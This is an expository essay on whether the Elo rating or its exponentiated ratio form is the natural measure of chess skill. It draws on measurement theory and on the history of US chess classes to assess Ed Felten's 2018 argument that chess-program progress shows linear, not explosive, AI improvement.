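# Choosing a natural measure of intelligence on a task: chess ratings, rival scales and AI progress

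## How chess ratings work and the question they raise

The Elo rating system estimates the strength of chess players from the results of their games. Arpad Elo, a physics professor at Marquette University, developed it for the US Chess Federation, which began using it in 1960. FIDE, the World Chess Federation, adopted it in 1970. A rating is a single number, about 1000 for a novice and 2700 or more for a world champion. The difference between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points each will score against the other.

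Chess programs have ratings too, and the ratings of the best ones climbed at a nearly steady pace from the 1980s to the late 2010s. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten, writing on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), used this record to argue that machine intelligence might grow far more slowly than the computing power behind it. Some readers answered that the steady pace came from the choice of scale. On a different scale, which predicts results exactly as well, the same programs had improved exponentially. Felten replied that one of the two scales is the natural one. Judging that reply requires knowing what a rating is.

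### From game results to ratings

A win at chess is worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. A player's expected score is the average number of points he or she takes per game against a given opponent. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the formula that US Chess now applies to most players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. For a player who is 200 points stronger, −D/400 is −0.5, ten to the power of −0.5 is 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76, so that player should take 76% of the points. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and equal ratings give 50%. FIDE (2023) still prints a table in its rating regulations that follows a slightly different curve, the bell curve Arpad Elo started from. That table gives 64%, 76% and 92% for leads of 100, 200 and 400 points.

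Because many chess games end in draws, which count as half a point, a player's expected score is higher than their chance of winning. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, counted results in more than seven million FIDE-rated games. When White was rated about 2500 and Black about 2300, White won 69% of the games, drew 17% and lost 13%, for 78% of the points. The formula gives 76%. The difference is roughly what one would expect from the advantage of moving first, which the formula leaves out. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found that advantage to be worth about 35 rating points among players rated 2000 and above.

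After each event, the federation updates a player's rating by subtracting the points the formula predicted from the points the player scored, multiplying the difference by a constant called K, and adding the result to the old rating. FIDE sets K at 20 for most established adult players below 2400. A player rated 1750 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1950, so a win raises the lower-rated player's rating by 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points. A draw would raise it by about 5 points, and a loss would lower it by about 5. A player whose rating is too low keeps scoring more than predicted, so the rating rises until the predictions match the results.

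The shape of the curve rests on the assumption that odds multiply. If A takes two points for every one that B takes in their games, and B takes three for every one against C, then A should take six for every one against C. Rating differences have to add, so A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, defined the rating difference as a multiple of the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two players' shares of the points. He took the multiplication of odds from a 1955 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. With 400 points to each factor of ten, odds of 2 to 1 are worth 120 points, odds of 3 to 1 are worth 191, and odds of 6 to 1 are worth their sum, 311. The assumption could be false of real players, since C might know exactly how to meet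 A's style, but it can be tested against game records.

The predictions don't determine the zero point or the size of the unit. If a federation added 1,000 points to everybody's rating, the differences between ratings would stay the same, and so would the expected scores. Elo called the numbers given to any level of skill "entirely arbitrary". The 400 is also a convenience. American players already thought in classes 200 points wide, and dividing by 400 gives odds of 3.16 to 1 for a gap of one class, very close to the 3.17 to 1 that the bell curve had given.

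### The same predictions from ratios

One can make the same predictions with ratios instead of differences. Take a player's Elo rating R and compute 10^(R/400). The result is the player's exponentiated rating, which Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, named ExpElo. Write a and b for the exponentiated ratings of players A and B, and multiply the top and bottom of Elo's formula by a. It becomes:

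expected score of A = a / (a + b)

So the two players divide the points in proportion to their exponentiated ratings. ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* explains the system to chess players in the same way. For the players rated 1750 and 1950, the exponentiated ratings are about 23,700 and 75,000. The second is 3.16 times the first and makes up 76% of their sum.

| Elo difference | Ratio of exponentiated ratings | Expected score of the stronger player |
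|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |

No number of game results could favour the Elo version over the exponentiated one, or the reverse, because both give the same predictions. Both scales are also partly arbitrary, since adding a constant to every Elo rating leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does the equivalent step of multiplying every exponentiated rating by a constant.

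The ratio version is older. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 and tried it out on the New York tournament of 1924. In *Introductory note to 1928*, Glickman knows of no earlier publication of the model for chess strength, and shows that taking logarithms of Zermelo's strengths gives the version that uses differences. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, so statisticians now call the exponentiated rating a Bradley–Terry strength. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) lists educational assessment and the development of large language models among the model's current uses. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* records that Bradley and Terry advised people to work with the logarithms if they were interested in the differences between the things compared.

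Arpad Elo printed both scales side by side in a table in his book. A novice has 1,000 on both. An expert has 2,000 on the difference scale and 316,200 on the ratio scale, and the world champion has 2,700 and 17,780,000. Elo observed that most sports had preferred difference scales, and added that ratio scales are unflattering to the ordinary player.

### A straight line or an exponential curve

That table compares two fixed players, a novice and a champion. With a series of ever stronger players, the choice of scale affects what progress looks like. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* followed the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list from 1984 to 2018. It treats the trend in Elo as linear and reports no jump equal to ten years of ordinary progress. The only departure it describes as notable is a jump equal to four years of ordinary progress in 2008, when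 the association introduced faster machines and a much stronger program at the same time.

Felten, on the Princeton CITP blog, put the historical pace of improvement in the best chess program at about 50 Elo points a year. Progress at that pace is linear on the Elo scale. A gain of 50 points multiplies the exponentiated rating by 10^(50/400), which is 1.33, so the best program improves by about 33% a year on the exponentiated scale. Its exponentiated rating doubles with every 120 points, or every 2.4 years. Over thirty years, the best program gains 1,500 points and its exponentiated rating rises by a factor of 10^3.75, about 5,600.

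| Years elapsed | Gain in Elo | Exponentiated rating, as a multiple of the start | Expected score against the starting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 500 | 18 | 95% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 | 99.7% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 5,623 | 99.98% |

Each year's best program would take about 57% of the points against the previous year's best, and both middle columns reflect this pattern. Adding up the yearly advantages gives a line, while compounding them gives an exponential. The last column shows the same thirty years a third way, with nearly all the progress in the first ten.

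The same holds outside chess. Exponentiating a quantity that grows by equal amounts in equal times gives one that grows by equal percentages, and taking the logarithm reverses this. Both operations rescale the numbers with an increasing function, which keeps the performers in the same order but may change the gaps between them. Felten concluded that for any improving quantity, one can choose a metric that grows linearly or one that grows exponentially. In fact, the choice is wider, because a suitable increasing function can turn a trend that keeps rising into any other curve that keeps rising, such as one that barely moves for twenty years and then shoots up.

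The figure of 33% also depends on the base of the exponential, which Felten did not specify when he described ExpElo as the result of exponentiating the Elo rating. Using 10^(R/400) is attractive because the ratio of two players' values is then the odds between them. But 10^(R/800) would give the same predictions if one squared the ratios first, and on that scale the programs improve by 15% a year and take 4.8 years to double. Changing the base keeps the growth exponential but changes its rate, so a growth rate for chess skill means little until one has fixed what the number stands for.

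### Felten's argument of January 2018

Felten's subject was the Singularity, a hypothetical future moment when machine intelligence explodes. The series opened on 3 January with Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, which quotes I. J. Good's classic 1965 statement of the idea. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good also wrote the paper on chess players that gave Arpad Elo the chain of odds. Felten treated the Singularity as a claim about growth rates. Before discussing chess, he suggested that people can recognise exponential growth by looking at how a quantity is usually measured. Economists give the growth of national income in percent per year, and Felten took that as a sign that income tends to grow exponentially.

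The next day, in the second post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten argued that gains in computing power bring sharply diminishing returns in the things people care about. Computing power had grown by 60% a year for decades, and the performance of algorithms had also grown exponentially. Yet the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in close to a straight line for more than thirty years. Felten called the Elo rating "the natural measure of chess-playing skill", without arguing for the description, and concluded that exponential improvements in the inputs had produced only linear improvement in the output. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) reproduced the passage the same day.

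Felten argued that if designing machines is like playing chess in this respect, a machine that improves its own design gets barely more than linear growth and no explosion. He added that those who predict an explosion need to explain why design should be different. The dispute is still about growth. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis relies on undersupported growth assumptions, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* works out which growth rates would lead to a vertical asymptote.

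Some readers objected to the word "linear", writing that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Their objection is understandable, because on the exponentiated scale both the inputs and the output grow exponentially, and the contrast Felten drew between them becomes only a difference in speed. Other readers pointed out that the graph didn't include AlphaZero, the new self-taught program from Google's DeepMind.

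Felten responded to both complaints in the third post, on 8 January. Felten conceded that Elo and ExpElo make equivalent predictions and are "equally compelling from an abstract mathematical standpoint". The remaining question, for Felten, was which is the "most natural measure" of intelligence at the task, and for chess Felten chose Elo. Felten defended the choice briefly, noting that chess officials adopted Elo's system long before anyone was arguing about AI in these terms, and that the federation's skill classes, from master and expert down through the lettered classes, are all 200 Elo points wide. Felten then asked, "So why should we switch to a different metric for thinking about AI?" Felten thus treated the officials' practice as evidence about what chess skill is, and left it to the critics to give a reason for departing from it. In the rest of the post, Felten argued that growth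 would soon level off on either scale because the best programs were approaching perfect play.

In the fourth post, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten concluded from the chess discussion that putting numbers on intelligence to support claims of exponential growth is "fraught with complexity". The post then turns to tasks such as image recognition, where the usual measure is the error rate, the share of cases in which a system gives the wrong answer. Felten's model, which Freedom to Tinker (2018) carries in full, assigns one value to a right answer and a lower value to a wrong one. Suppose that people err in 5% of cases, and that a machine starts at 20% and halves its error rate every year. For two years the machine is no use, since people still do the job at least as well. In the third year it gets 2.5 more cases in a hundred right than people do, in the fourth it adds another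 1.25, and each later gain is half the one before. The error rate falls exponentially throughout, but the value of the work looks roughly like a single step up. As with chess, the shape of progress depends on the measure, but Felten had a reason to look at value per decision, since it measures something people want from the system.

The most radical objection came from a reader, Sami Liedes, in a comment under the third post. He wrote that the choice between Elo and ExpElo misses the point because intelligences can only be put in order, so any number attached to them is arbitrary, and so is any statement about how fast that number grows. Felten replied on the Princeton CITP page that this is "arguably correct for chess", but that many other AI tasks have a very clear natural measure, such as error rate. He conceded a lot, because if only the order of chess programs is meaningful, the straight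 line in the 4 January post is no better justified than the exponential curve that readers wanted instead. But Liedes's premise is too strong even for chess. Game results also show whether a program takes 57% or 95% of the points from an opponent, which a ranking alone doesn't record.

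## What different kinds of scale allow one to say

Liedes held that one can only put intelligences in order. Felten's straight line needs more than an order, because a trend is straight only if 50 points near the bottom of the scale represent the same improvement as 50 points near the top. Scientists argued about such assumptions long before anyone rated a chess program. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee of physicists and psychologists whether human sensation can be measured. The committee's 19 members still disagreed when they issued their final report in 1940. One of them wrote that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is meaningless until somebody explains what adding two sensations means.

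The committee had used a loudness scale devised by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens and a colleague as its test case. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that measurement comes in several forms, and that it is sensible to ask which form a scale has.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Stevens classified scales by how much one can change the numbers and still have them serve their purpose. Scales that allow more changes contain less information.

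| Type of scale | Permitted rescaling | Example | A claim that survives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Quartz is harder than gypsum |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | It warmed up twice as much before noon as after |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Temperature in kelvins | This gas has twice the temperature of that one |

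Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, which are equally spaced on both scales. But 20 is twice 10 and 68 isn't twice 50, so calling the second temperature "twice as hot" as the first depends on the arbitrary zero of the Celsius scale. The Kelvin scale's zero isn't arbitrary, because it is absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. On that scale 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 283 and 293 kelvins, so the second is about 3.5% hotter than the first.

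This gives a test of meaningfulness: a claim is about the thing measured only if it stays true under every permitted rescaling. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, show how easily a comparison of averages can fail this test. Suppose one group has ordinal scores of 1, 4 and 5, and another has 2, 3 and 6. The second group has the higher mean, 3.67 against 3.33. If 1 and 2 stay the same but 3, 4, 5 and 6 become 2.1, 5, 6 and 6.1, everybody keeps the same place in the order, yet the first group now has the higher mean, 4 against 3.4. The first group has the higher median both times. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, warn that nobody has settled when passing this test is enough to make a claim meaningful, but it is still a good way to catch claims that are only about the numbers.

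### Three chess players

Take players rated 1600, 1800 and 2400. Is the second gap three times as large as the first?

| Scale | Weakest player | Middle player | Strongest player | First gap to second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 1 to 3 |
| 10^(Elo/800) | 100 | 178 | 1,000 | 1 to 10.6 |
| Exponentiated rating, 10^(Elo/400) | 10,000 | 31,623 | 1,000,000 | 1 to 45 |
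| Expected score against the weakest player | 50% | 76% | 99% | 1 to 0.9 |

All four rows put the players in the same order, but the relative sizes of the gaps differ, and on the last scale the second gap is the smaller one. If chess ratings were purely ordinal, as Liedes supposed, nobody could even say which gap is larger.

The results of games contain more than an order, though. The player rated 1800 should take 76% of the points from the one rated 1600. If we add players rated 2000 and 2200, each player from 2000 to 2400 should also take 76% from the next one down. So one 76% step separates the players rated 1600 and 1800, and three such steps separate those rated 1800 and 2400, whichever scale one uses. Each step is an addition of 200 on the Elo scale and a multiplication by 3.16 on the exponentiated scale.

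The four steps are not necessarily equal amounts of skill. In exponentiated ratings they measure 21,623, 68,377, 216,228 and 683,772. Someone who says that the second gap is three times the first has counted the steps correctly, but has also assumed that steps with equal winning chances are equal in size. The game results support the count, but Felten and his critics disagree about that assumption.

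The exponentiated rating is a ratio scale, which is a reason to prefer it to the Elo scale, though not necessarily a decisive one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the philosopher Toby Ord with pointing out this advantage. A player with a strength of zero loses to everybody, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. The Elo scale has no such zero, so a rating of 2,000 isn't twice a rating of 1,000 in any useful sense.

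But the advantage is only notational. Adding a constant to every Elo rating is the same as multiplying every exponentiated rating by a constant, and Luce and Suppes treat scales that allow these two changes as two forms of a single type, one using all the real numbers and the other only the positive ones. The zero of the exponentiated scale corresponds to minus infinity in Elo, and doubling the odds corresponds to a gain of about 120 points.

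### Earning equal intervals from order alone

We have a physical reason to call two gaps in length equal. We can lay rods end to end, find that two short ones reach as far as a long one, and assign them numbers that add up in the same way. The physicist Norman Campbell, a member of the British committee, thought that all fundamental measurement needed some such way of joining things, and there is none for sensations or chess players.

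In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey found a way around the difficulty, now called additive conjoint measurement. It requires two factors that together produce an effect, but one needs to know only the order of the effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of a gas, whose volume depends on its temperature and pressure. If the volumes follow the right kind of pattern as temperature and pressure vary, one can construct scales for both without already having a scale for volume.

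A test illustrates the right kind of pattern. Three students each tried many questions at three levels of difficulty, and the table gives the share each got right at each level.

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Ben | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Cara | 67% | 80% | 89% |

The first requirement is that the students keep the same order at every level, and the levels the same order for every student. In Luce and Suppes's graphical version, the curves plotted for each student mustn't cross. Cancellation is also required. Ann does as well on medium questions as Ben does on hard ones, so the step from Ann to Ben makes up for the step from medium to hard. Ben does as well on easy questions as Cara does on medium ones, so the step from Ben to Cara makes up for the step from easy to medium. The step from Ann to Cara should therefore make up for the step from easy to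 hard, which means Ann should do exactly as well on easy questions as Cara does on hard ones. They do, since both score 67%.

If Cara had instead got only 60% of the hard questions right, the students and the levels would still be in the same order throughout, but the condition would fail. Stretching or squeezing the percentages could not turn each one into a student's number plus a question's number, because the two ties in the table would force a third tie that isn't there. The method therefore doesn't just assume that such numbers exist, since the data can show that they don't.

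Luce and Suppes state that when these conditions and two more technical ones hold, each student and each question can be given a number so that adding the student's number to the question's reproduces the order of all the cells. The technical conditions are, roughly, that no difference is infinitely larger than another and that the factors vary finely enough. The numbers are unique except for the zero points and a common unit, so they form an interval scale. In the table, Ann, Ben and Cara can have 0, 1 and 2, and the hard, medium and easy questions can have −1, 0 and 1.

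### The Rasch model and its claim to intervals

The percentages in the table come from the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It makes a student's chance of a right answer depend only on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

As the Effective Altruism Forum post points out, this is Elo's formula in different units, with a question in place of the opponent. *Fundamental Measurement*, an article supporting the model, quotes a strong claim by the psychologist Hubert Brogden, who wrote in 1977 that data fitting the Rasch model will satisfy the cancellation condition, and that persons and questions are then measured on an interval scale with a common unit.

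This is mathematically right, but the model requires every question to separate strong students from weak ones equally sharply, and many real tests don't meet that requirement. Test designers therefore often add a second number for each question, its slope. When slopes differ, the curves cross, so one question is harder than another for weak students but easier for strong ones. This violates the first requirement of conjoint measurement. Benchmarks for AI models have the same problem. A designer can remove the questions that don't fit, but then the rest fit well partly because the designer selected them.

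It is also unclear where the intervals come from. If test questions were perfect, everyone above a question's threshold of ability would get it right and everyone below would get it wrong. The results would rank the students but show nothing about the distances between them. The psychologist Joel Michell finds this suspicious, since an interval scale that vanishes as the instrument improves may never have measured intervals at all. The Forum post replies that a question with a sharp threshold isn't obviously a better instrument, because it yields only a yes or no, while a question with a smooth curve yields a probability. This reply works only if the unpredictability is part of the ability itself and isn't just noise. The same worry applies to chess ratings. If the stronger player won every game, the results would give a ranking but no finite rating differences, so the size of an Elo gap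 depends entirely on how often the weaker player wins or draws.

### Michell's charge

Michell's larger complaint is that psychologists assume the traits they study are quantities and never test the assumption. Classic intelligence tests are an example. The tester ranks people by total score and then assigns numbers that form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The procedure itself makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145. Luce and Suppes, who did not oppose measurement in psychology, left ability testing out of their survey for much the same reason, remarking that "no axioms were or are provided".

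Psychologists have several replies. Stevens had conceded in 1946 that most of their scales were ordinal and that taking means of them was strictly illegitimate, but he didn't want to outlaw the practice because it often led to fruitful results. This defends the use of means but doesn't show that the scales have equal intervals. Users of the Rasch model reply more directly that they do run the risk Michell asks for, because a badly fitting test counts against the assumption. Vessonen argues in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* that the two traditions work in isolation but could each supply part of what is needed to interpret a measurement's numbers.

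The Rasch users' answer seems the best of these, at least where nobody has picked the questions to suit the model. Chess meets that condition fairly well, because federations rate the games people actually play, and those games can contradict the assumption that odds multiply. Michell's charge is therefore weaker against Elo ratings than against IQ. However, Felten's dispute would remain unsettled even if the games fit the assumption perfectly.

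### Sums or products

In the earlier example, we gave Ann, Ben and Cara the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and added −1, 0 or 1 for the question. We could also give them 1, 2 and 4, and multiply by ½, 1 or 2. The products are the odds of a right answer, and they put the cells in the same order as the sums do. But Cara's lead over Ben is equal to Ben's lead over Ann on the first set of numbers, and twice as large on the second.

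The cancellation condition doesn't settle whether to add or multiply, because it involves neither operation. Luce and Suppes note that exponentiating the additive numbers always gives a multiplicative version. Luce (1965) does this for moving objects ordered by kinetic energy, where mass and velocity each contribute a number and one can either add the numbers or multiply their exponentials. Physicists conventionally multiply, but Luce and Narens (1983) call the additive version, which uses logarithms, "equally satisfactory". So if this theory could show that Elo is more than an ordinal scale, it would show the same for Elo's exponential.

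Physicists write mass as volume times density, although the order of masses alone would permit a sum of logarithms just as well. Their reason for multiplying comes from a second operation, combining volumes, which the order of masses doesn't include. If one volume of oil balances a certain volume of water, and a second volume of oil balances another, the two volumes of oil together balance the two volumes of water. Luce and Suppes show that this extra fact ties the multiplicative scale to the ordinary scale of volume, up to a choice of exponent.

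A second operation doesn't always single out one scale. Luce and Suppes describe two scales of utility, the value that people place on outcomes. One suits choices between gambles, and the other, related to it by a logarithm, can suit cases where people receive two things at once. Both are ratio scales, but averages computed on them may not agree. Luce and Suppes say the choice of scale depends on the question being asked.

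### Rods at right angles

Even length, the standard example of a natural quantity, leaves room for choice. Eddon's *Intrinsic Explanations and Numerical Representations* describes the philosopher Brian Ellis's example of people who measure length by joining rods at right angles. Two one-inch rods laid end to end reach as far as a two-inch rod, but when they are joined at right angles, their free ends are only √2, or about 1.41, inches apart. If joining two equal rods is taken to double the length, then for Ellis's people a 1.41-inch rod is twice as long as a one-inch rod.

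When two rods are joined at right angles and measured in a straight line between their free ends, their lengths in inches don't add up. Rods of 3 and 4 inches span 5 inches. Their lengths do add up in a unit Ellis called the dinch, for "diagonal inch". A rod's length in dinches is the square of its length in inches, so the same rods measure 9 and 16 dinches and together span 25. The dinch scale is consistent and puts all rods in the usual order. Ellis concluded that only convenience, including the simplicity of physical laws, favours the usual way of measuring length.

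Bozin (1998), in *Alternative Combining Operations in Extensive Measurement*, denies that joining rods at right angles is a way of combining lengths. *Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement* argues that the way things are joined identifies the quantity, so a different way of joining means a different quantity. This argument has some merit, since a rod's length in dinches is the area of the square built on it.

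Eddon's objection is different, and more useful for the chess dispute. Either way of joining rods can give both inches and dinches if an operation other than ordinary addition can represent the joining. For rods laid end to end, one combines two lengths in dinches by adding their square roots and squaring the result, so 1 and 1 make 4 dinches, which is two inches. The dinch therefore shows that the numbers are conventional, but nothing about the rods. *The Conventionality of Real Valued Quantities* reports that the founders of the theory knew this about their own representations, and warns against inferring the nature of a quantity from a conventional choice of numbers. On this view, it would be a mistake to infer from the straight Elo line that chess skill itself grows by equal amounts, or from the exponential curve that it multiplies.

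*Fundamental Measurement* proposes a way of joining test-takers that might do for skill what laying rods end to end does for length. Two people answer the same question independently, and try again until both are right or both are wrong. Suppose that on a medium question Ben is right two times in three and Cara four times in five. On each try, they are both right in 8 cases out of 15 and both wrong in 1, so their joint odds are 8 to 1, the product of their separate odds of 2 and 4. The logarithms of the odds therefore add under this rule, which favours a scale like Elo's.

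But it is just as easy to invent a rule that favours the other side, though ordinary chess uses neither. Suppose three players entered a contest with a single winner, and each player's chance of winning was proportional to their exponentiated rating. The chance that one of two allies won would then depend on the sum of the allies' exponentiated ratings. For two allies rated 1800, that sum would be 63,246, against 100,000 for an opponent rated 2000, so one or the other ally would win 39% of the time.

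## The argument from chess practice: evenly spaced skill classes

Game results don't settle whether to add or multiply, and ordinary chess has no way of combining players that would. Felten appealed instead to the people who run the game. "For classifying human chess performance, Elo was chosen," he wrote on the Princeton CITP blog, and he took the evenly spaced classes of the US Chess Federation as a sign of what chess skill is. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

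1. Chess officials sort players into classes 200 Elo points wide.
2. By making the classes equally wide, officials treat equal Elo differences as equal steps of skill.
3. People who know a skill well are good judges of its steps.
4. So the Elo rating is the natural measure of chess skill.

The strength of the classes as evidence depends on how officials drew them. If officials had first sorted players into masters, experts and so on by judgment, and the boundaries had later turned out to be 200 Elo points apart, that would be a surprising discovery about chess. But the even spacing would be a result of the method if they had simply divided the rating scale every 200 points.

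### Classes before Elo

The classes are older than Elo's formula. The US federation, then known as the USCF, printed its first national rating list in November 1950, ten years before it adopted Elo's system. According to *First USCF Rating Lists* (2020), the federation sorted 2,306 players into classes, and every class with both an upper and a lower limit was 200 points wide. Kenneth Harkness, a chess editor and organiser, devised the rating system, which FIDE also used until 1970, according to the World Chess Hall of Fame's *Kenneth Harkness*.

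By June 1961, when Arpad Elo explained his new system in *Chess Life*, the USCF's magazine, the limits were 100 points lower. The table shows both sets of limits. The last column uses a count of established US players in 1983 from Elo's book.

| Class | Limits in 1950 | Limits in 1961 | Exponentiated rating at the lower limit of 1961 | Players within the 1961 limits in 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
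| Senior Master | 2500–2699 | 2400 and above | 1,000,000 | 150 |
| Master | 2300–2499 | 2200–2399 | 316,228 | 746 |
| Expert | 2100–2299 | 2000–2199 | 100,000 | 2,631 |
| Class A | 1900–2099 | 1800–1999 | 31,623 | 5,173 |
| Class B | 1700–1899 | 1600–1799 | 10,000 | 7,626 |
| Class C | 1500–1699 | 1400–1599 | 3,162 | 7,107 |

The federation moved the class limits before Elo was involved. *USCF Rating Lists in the 1950s* (2017) notes that the federation announced new classifications with its list of May 1956, three years before Elo's committee began work. *Early U.S. Ratings* (2017) records that a year later the federation listed William Lombardy as a Senior Master with a rating of 2464. In 1950 that rating would have made him a Master. So officials moved every boundary by half a class and kept each class 200 points wide.

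Harkness's points were not Elo points, however. For events of more than nine games, Elo reports, Harkness used this rule:

performance rating = average rating of the opponents + 10 × (percentage score − 50)

On Harkness's scale, a player who scored 70% had performed 200 points, or one class, above the opposition. A score of 90% meant two classes, and three classes would have required 110%. The scale had equal steps in percentage score, whereas Elo's has equal steps in the log-odds. On Elo's scale, a lead of one class corresponds to an expected score of 76%, two classes to 91% and three classes to 97%. The two scales agree fairly well for moderate differences. But if even spacing reflects what officials regard as equal steps of skill, the officials of 1950 held a different view from the one Felten attributes to them.

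For shorter events, Harkness took the average rating of a player's opponents and added 50 points for each win in excess of losses. A player rated 2200 who won all six games against opponents averaging 1800 therefore had a performance rating of 2100, and could lose points despite a perfect score. Elo was dissatisfied with rules like this one, so he started from probability theory. But he kept the 200-point classes because players were used to them. He said the classes were "already steeped in tradition" when he arrived.

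Elo then gave the tradition a statistical meaning. A player performs better on some days than on others, and the standard deviation measures how widely those performances spread around their average. About two-thirds fall within one standard deviation of the average. Elo defined the standard deviation as 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or 283 points, so a 200-point lead is 0.71 standard deviations. On the bell curve, that corresponds to an expected score of 76%.

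In *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (University at Buffalo, 2024), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan points out that Elo's class only approximates a 75% expected score. An exact 75% would need 191 points, an awkward width for a class.

It helps Felten's case that nobody derived the classes from Elo's formula, which underlies the metric he wanted to defend. But the classes still depend on rating numbers, because the federation made them by dividing Harkness's existing numerical scale every 200 points. This is much closer to dividing a scale at round numbers than to finding equal steps that experts had identified without a scale.

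### Titles and other ladders

International titles are closer to a set of skill classes defined without ratings. FIDE was already awarding the titles of grandmaster and international master in 1950, twenty years before it adopted Elo's system. When Elo later described which players belonged in each class, he put most grandmasters and most international masters in the same one, between 2400 and 2600.

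FIDE now requires a rating of 2300 for the title of FIDE Master, 2400 for International Master and 2500 for Grandmaster. The two higher titles also require norms, which are sufficiently good results in strong tournaments. These thresholds are also evenly spaced, but they are 100 points apart rather than 200. It is more plausible that FIDE wanted finer distinctions among the players it cares most about than that each title marks the same step in skill as a class. If it did, going from 2300 to 2500 would be as large an improvement as going from 1600 to 2000.

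The US classes do not distinguish between players at the very top. Magnus Carlsen is more than two class widths above a typical international master, who can expect about one draw in ten games against him, according to the University at Buffalo notes. Both would be Senior Masters in the US system. At the other end, the 1950 list put everyone below 1500 in Class D.

The Correspondence Chess League of America once ranked players in classes without a rating scale. Players moved up a class when they won seven games out of ten and down when they lost seven. Go players have traditionally based their ranks on handicaps. Each of these systems has a rule for what counts as a step, but the rules don't define a common unit.

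### What a class is for

In December 1953 the chess columnist Eliot Hearst described the Manhattan Chess Club's weekly rapid tournaments (reprinted in *Early U.S. Ratings*). About 40 players competed in classes A, B and C, with prizes in each, so players had a chance of winning something as they worked their way up. The June 1961 issue of the USCF's *Chess Life* reports that a San Francisco club gave a trophy for the best score by a player rated under 2000, and that three players received a B prize at a New Jersey tournament.

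Elo explained the width of a class in similar terms. He wrote that when everybody in a tournament belongs to one class, the weakest player on a good day plays about as well as the strongest on a bad day, and "no one is badly outclassed". This standard for good competition applies to beginners as much as to masters. Equal Elo differences mean equal winning chances, so organisers who want the top player in each class to have the same advantage over the bottom one will make the classes equally wide in Elo points, whatever they believe about amounts of skill.

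The same organiser could use exponentiated ratings. On that scale, each class in the table starts at 3.16 times the lower limit of the class below. A federation that had always published exponentiated ratings could therefore have had the same classes, with the same players and prizes, and would have described them as evenly spaced by ratio. The classes look like evidence for Elo only because we read their limits in Elo points.

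A federation that believed in the exponentiated scale could have made its classes equally wide on that scale, but the classes would have been useless. Between ratings of 1000 and 2600, the exponentiated rating runs from 316 to about 3.2 million. If that range were divided into eight equal classes, the lowest would extend to an Elo rating of about 2240, and about 98% of the established US players of 1983 would have been in it or below it. Officials would have avoided such classes even if they had been certain that exponentiated ratings measured the true amount of skill.

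Officials seem to have chosen 200-point intervals because they gave playable sections with memorable limits. The distribution of players doesn't directly explain the even spacing. Class B had ten times as many players as the Master class in 1983, so if officials had wanted classes of similar size, they would have made the higher ones much wider.

According to the University at Buffalo notes, the Hungarian writer László Mérő extended the class beyond chess. He treated a 75% expected score as a unit of skill for any human contest and used it to compare how deep different games are. Chess has about eleven such units between an adult beginner and the world champion, while the best and worst teams in American professional football are only about two units apart. This is a useful comparison, but it depends on the number of units, which is the same on both scales.

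### Did officials reject the other scale?

Elo reports that in the 1960s FIDE received proposals for rating systems in which the value of a win depended on the opponent's strength. In a typical one, the ratio of two players' ratings was supposed to equal the ratio of their shares of the points, which makes the rating an exponentiated one. FIDE adopted Elo's system in 1970 over what he called "a welter of alternative proposals".

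This supports Felten's claim that officials chose Elo, but Elo's objections to the alternative were practical. Rating calculations constantly require the average strength of a field, and ratio ratings make that awkward. On the Elo scale, players rated 1600 and 2400 average 2000. Their exponentiated ratings are 10,000 and 1,000,000, whose ordinary average of 505,000 corresponds to an Elo rating of 2281. To get the equivalent of 2000, one has to multiply the two exponentiated ratings and take the square root. Elo also worried that ratings in the proposed system would drift downwards and be hard to correct. These are good reasons for a federation to prefer his scale, but none of them depends on the gap between 1600 and 1800 being the same amount of skill as the gap between 2200 and 2400.

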